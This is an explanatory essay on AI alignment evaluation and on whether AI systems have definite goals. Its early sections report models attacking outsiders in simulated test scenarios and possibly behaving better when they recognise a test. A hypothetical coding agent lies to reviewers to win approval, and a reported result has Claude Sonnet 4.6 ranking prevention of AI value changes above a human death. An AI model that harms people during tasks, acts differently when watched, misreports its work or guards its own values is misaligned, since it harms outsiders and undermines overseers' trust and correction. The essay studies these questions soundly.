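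Some of the rates are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would toward real people. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate could have been higher in a longer test.

### Better training or better recognition of tests

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often in these scenarios. They also showed much more awareness that the scenarios might be alignment tests. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterward, it identified alignment testing as a purpose of the exercise 45% of the time. Either better training or better recognition of tests would explain the drop in attacks.

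XenoSpectrum writes that the two organizations do not agree on the reason. By its account, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized an evaluation. AISI's researchers do say that they cannot confidently attribute the result to better alignment rather than greater awareness of being evaluated. They add that models that suspected an alignment test in the replays generally did not attack, and that this may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did so well.

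In September, when it assessed four other incidents, Anthropic had hypothesized that changes to its training reduced biased reasoning. It supported this with an experiment in which more alignment training lowered the rate on a test the models had not trained on. But it was cautious about how far the newer models' better conduct in a simulated replica of one incident would carry over to the real world. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the press report implies. Anthropic proposes a cause that may have contributed to the improvement, AISI says that its results cannot show how much of the improvement is real, and both could be right.

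A rough calculation suggests that test recognition alone could explain the lower attack rates only if the models suspected a test in nearly every run. A model that never attacked when it suspected a test, and otherwise attacked in 60% of runs like Mythos 5, would attack in 30% of runs if it suspected a test half the time. It would have to suspect a test in more than 98% of runs to match Opus 5's attack rate of 1%, and in 99.5% to match Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%. Such high levels of suspicion are possible, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, but it seems more likely that something besides recognition also changed.

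Whatever changed, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still attacked frequently in AISI's replays, which began with an attack already under way. In Anthropic's simulated replica, they took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models may be much less likely to start an attack on an outsider but only somewhat less likely to continue one.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic tracks how often awareness of a test shapes its models' choices. In its automated audits, the share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the more recent Mythos 5.2. But cheema complains that the latest system card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Researchers could find out by reducing a newer model's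 internal signs of suspicion and running it through the same 100 scenarios. If attacks stayed near 1%, the improvement would have come mostly from training. If they rose toward 60%, it would have come mostly from the model recognizing the test.

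## Is there always a fact about which goal a system has?

When several goals fit the evidence equally well, the system may have one of them even though we can't tell which, or there may be no further fact to know. Coherent diffraction imaging is an example of the first case, because the sample has a definite position that the detector doesn't record. The freezing point of water is an example of the second. Nobody could discover whether it is really 0 or 32 degrees, because the two numbers describe the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

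The coding agent raises both kinds of question. If nobody has shown it a reviewer who wants a false report, we don't know how often it would lie to one, but there is presumably an answer. Scoring a truthful report and a false one as 1 and 0 rather than 11 and 10 looks more like choosing a temperature scale. The hard cases are in between. Suppose we knew everything the agent would ever do and every number inside it, and honesty and approval still explained all of it equally well. Whether one of them would be its real goal depends on what a goal is, and philosophers disagree about that.

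### Interpreting Karl

In 1973, the philosopher Donald Davidson described "radical interpretation", the task of working out from scratch what someone believes, desires and means. Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behavior, as Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Lewis's reply, *Radical interpretation* (1974), allows the interpreter every physical fact about an imaginary man called Karl, including the particles that make up his body, his physical history, and what causes what inside him. An investigator who followed Davidson would have only an AI system's behavior to go on, while one who followed Lewis could also examine the network's internals.

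The interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires together, for the same reason that a planner and a reward have to be inferred together. A man who carries an umbrella may want to stay dry and think umbrellas keep off rain, or he may want to get wet and think they attract it. One of the constraints Lewis uses to narrow the choice is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. Another, the principle of charity, is that Karl should believe and desire roughly what we would in his place, which counts against the interpretation that the man wants to get wet.

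Charity resembles a prior, but a prior is a guess about a fact that doesn't depend on the guess. On the interpretationist view, to have a desire is to be interpretable in the right way, so if two interpretations satisfy every constraint equally well, no hidden fact makes one of them correct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the result is that there is never a single correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

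Charity is harder to defend for an AI system than for Karl, who is human like his interpreter. It would favor honesty as the coding agent's goal because we would want to be honest in its place, but our preference is poor evidence about what its training produced. Lewis later wrote, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that his question would be the right one if Karl were a unique being. It is unclear what belongs to a language model's kind, which might include copies of the same network, other models from the same developer, or the people whose writing it learned from.

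### Useful descriptions and inner causes

Someone who takes Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" toward a system treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its goals. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that, on this view, several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context.

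The choice between honesty and approval is still meaningful, because at most one of them can predict the agent's reports to both the original reviewer and the one with the release date. For someone who follows Dennett, there is no fact about which goal the agent has only if the candidate goals predict its behavior equally well in every situation, including untested ones.

On a contrary view, a goal is an internal state that helps to cause what the system does. (Davidson himself argued in 1963 that people's reasons cause their actions.) The views disagree about agents whose behavior never differs:

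| View | What fixes the goal | Could two agents that behave alike in every situation have different goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's radical interpretation | behavior, with constraints such as charity | no |
| Lewis's radical interpretation | all the physical facts, with similar constraints | possibly |
| Dennett's intentional stance | whatever best predicts behavior | no |
| Goals as inner causes | the states that produce the behavior | yes |

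Chalmers proposes to read goals from a model's internals. He wants interpretability research to recover propositional attitudes, which are attitudes toward a claim about the world, such as belief and desire. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's most important attitudes over time. Finding a concept inside a model is not enough, since "kill" and "humans" are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it. Finding the whole claim is not enough either. If the coding agent's activations represent "the reviewer will approve", the agent could be predicting approval, aiming for it, or supposing it for the sake of argument.

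Chalmers does not require a mind for this, and even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70. But the inner-cause view does not guarantee that every question about goals has an answer. The coding agent might contain a single quantity that rises when a report is both accurate and welcome, and nothing that tracks either property alone. It would then have no separate weights *h* and *a* to find. Chalmers expects that researchers may have to replace familiar categories such as belief and desire with more precise ones.

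### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

In their example, a mouse sees a block of cheese on its left or its right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The candidate goal gives the mouse 1 point for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation has three steps:

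1. For each average score the mouse could achieve, find the most random behavior that achieves it. The results follow the Boltzmann formula, with a different β for each level of skill.
2. Pick the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is log 2, which gives an 80% chance of moving toward the cheese.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability this model gives to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the same average for a coin flip.

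The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling all the points doesn't change the score, because β compensates. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

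We can apply MEG to a coding agent that is in fact purely honest, with β = 5. The scores below are averages per report:

| Candidate goal | Original reviewer only | Original reviewer and release-date reviewer, equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (*h* = 1, *a* = 0) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Mostly honesty (*h* = 0.7, *a* = 0.3) | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Approval (*h* = 0, *a* = 1) | 0.65 | 0 |

With the original reviewer, the agent is clearly goal-directed, but every candidate goal gets the same score. With both reviewers, the approval goal predicts no better than a coin flip, because any β that makes its predictions right for one reviewer makes them equally wrong for the other. A mixture of goals that is mostly honesty still scores almost as well as the true goal.

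The highest-scoring goal is not always the one the agent optimizes. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal behavior in a small simulated grid, then enlarged the region that counted as the goal. The score for the true goal fell, since reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying to reach it. But when they searched for the goal that best fit the behavior, its score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the region and so looked as if it valued only that part.

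The score also depends on which variables can be used to define a goal. If they include the system's own actions, any system that never varies its behavior gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Measuring how strongly a language model aims to produce the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may mean only that researchers didn't measure the right variables.

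### Is it in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections are weak because they rely on cases where MEG is 0. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so they argue that a mouse wandering at random counts as seeking it. Similarly, if every path ends in a black hole, the mouse seems to be collecting black holes. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that MEG is 0 when the cheese is missing, but reply that 0 is then also the highest score available. That is true, but a score of 0 still means that knowing the goal does not help predict the mouse's behavior.

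Their objection about granularity is more serious. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may or may not accept cream cheese. Similarly, the coding agent may want to tell the truth about tests, about its own work, or about everything. An experimenter could answer some of these questions, for example by swapping the cheese. Others may have no answer, because nothing about the mouse settles whether cream cheese counts. But this vagueness is limited, just as some men are plainly bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

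Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. This classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode their goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal. But the experimenters knew which task they had trained each network on, so there was a fact about each network's task that the classifier failed to find.

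Research on real mice gives them better support. In one study they cite, the animals' brain activity tracked their progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. An investigator who looked only for a stored description of the goal might find none, even in an animal that reliably reached the goal. But the progress signal is still an internal cause, and experimenters could measure it.

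In Rajcic and Søgaard's view, a score describes the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. That seems right, but it does not make the score a matter of opinion. A car's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the road or to another car, but once we have chosen, everyone should get the same speed. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

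### When no single goal fits

Hadamard's first condition, that a solution exists, can also fail if a system's choices are too inconsistent. For instance, if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can't assign the three outcomes numbers that match its preferences.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models for this. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them, swapping the order to cancel any preference for the first option. They then fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*):

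P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. These models also chose their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions. Some of the preferences were disturbing, and by this method GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

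Forcing a model to choose may produce a preference where there was none. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o a neutral option, it chose that option in 100% of comparisons between countries. Without it, GPT-4o favored some countries over others, but those forced choices may show only how the model breaks ties.

Coherent choices in one setting may also fail to carry over to another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on such choices during tasks like writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed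 by a factor of 2.47 between contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when writing a news article.

To test coherence, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, models passed this test in 59.5% of cases, and larger models did not clearly do better. The test is strict, because a single dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, and models did mostly choose a statement more often as it improved. But when they compared the versions directly, they ranked them correctly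 97.3% of the time, so they had not simply misunderstood which was better.

More recent evidence partly supports Mazeika and colleagues. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, and more capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Similarly, the coding agent might prefer to avoid the reviewer with the release date altogether, whether it was honest or approval-seeking.

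Even a coherent ranking of outcomes may not act as a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of seven models' held-out choices. They then promised the models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better work, since they won 76.8% of comparisons when told to try harder. They may not have believed the promise, but they did not ignore the sponsor completely, because their work got worse when the outcome was harmful.

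Together, these studies suggest that language models have a fairly stable broad ordering of outcomes, but not one exact set of weights that explains all their behavior. Suppose the coding agent has weights (0.7, 0.3) in formal audits and (0.3, 0.7) in casual chats. With β = 5, it tells the release-date reviewer the truth 88% of the time in audits and 12% of the time in chats. No single pair of weights fits both figures, and the average pair, (0.5, 0.5), predicts 50% in each. We can fit both by letting the weights depend on context, but this adds unknowns and can make non-uniqueness worse, because more goals will then fit any given record.

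### Goals that agree in every environment

Some different goals may never lead to different behavior. Amin and colleagues call two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment and with any additional task reward. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that two functions are equivalent exactly when they differ by a constant. Even doubling every reward can therefore change behavior. An agent with an honesty weight of 1 and an agent with a weight of 2 both tell the truth if nothing else is at stake, but a task bonus of 1.5 points for a false report would lead only the first to lie. Amin and colleagues regard the remaining ambiguity between equivalent rewards as "merely representational".

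This is convincing for predicting an agent that never changes. But developers often continue to train a model, which changes its parameters, so two agents with the same goal may respond differently to further training. Suppose an agent's honesty weight, *h*, is the product of two internal numbers, which are 1 and 1 in one agent and 2 and 0.5 in another. Both agents have *h* = 1, and if they are otherwise the same, they behave identically in every environment.

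Suppose both agents now go through the same training step, which lowers honesty. Ordinary gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on *h*, which here equals the other number. With a step size of 0.1, the first agent's numbers both become 0.9, so its honesty weight falls to 0.81. The second agent's numbers become 1.95 and 0.3, so its honesty weight falls to 0.585. If each has an approval weight of 0.7, both would have told the release-date reviewer the truth before this step, but only the first would do so now.

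Someone who defines goals by behavior could answer that the agents had the same goal and that one held it less firmly. That may be the better description, but a developer who plans further training would still need to know which agent was which. We could also count training among the environments where we compare agents. The two would then no longer be equivalent, and even someone who only wanted to predict behavior would have a reason to tell them apart.
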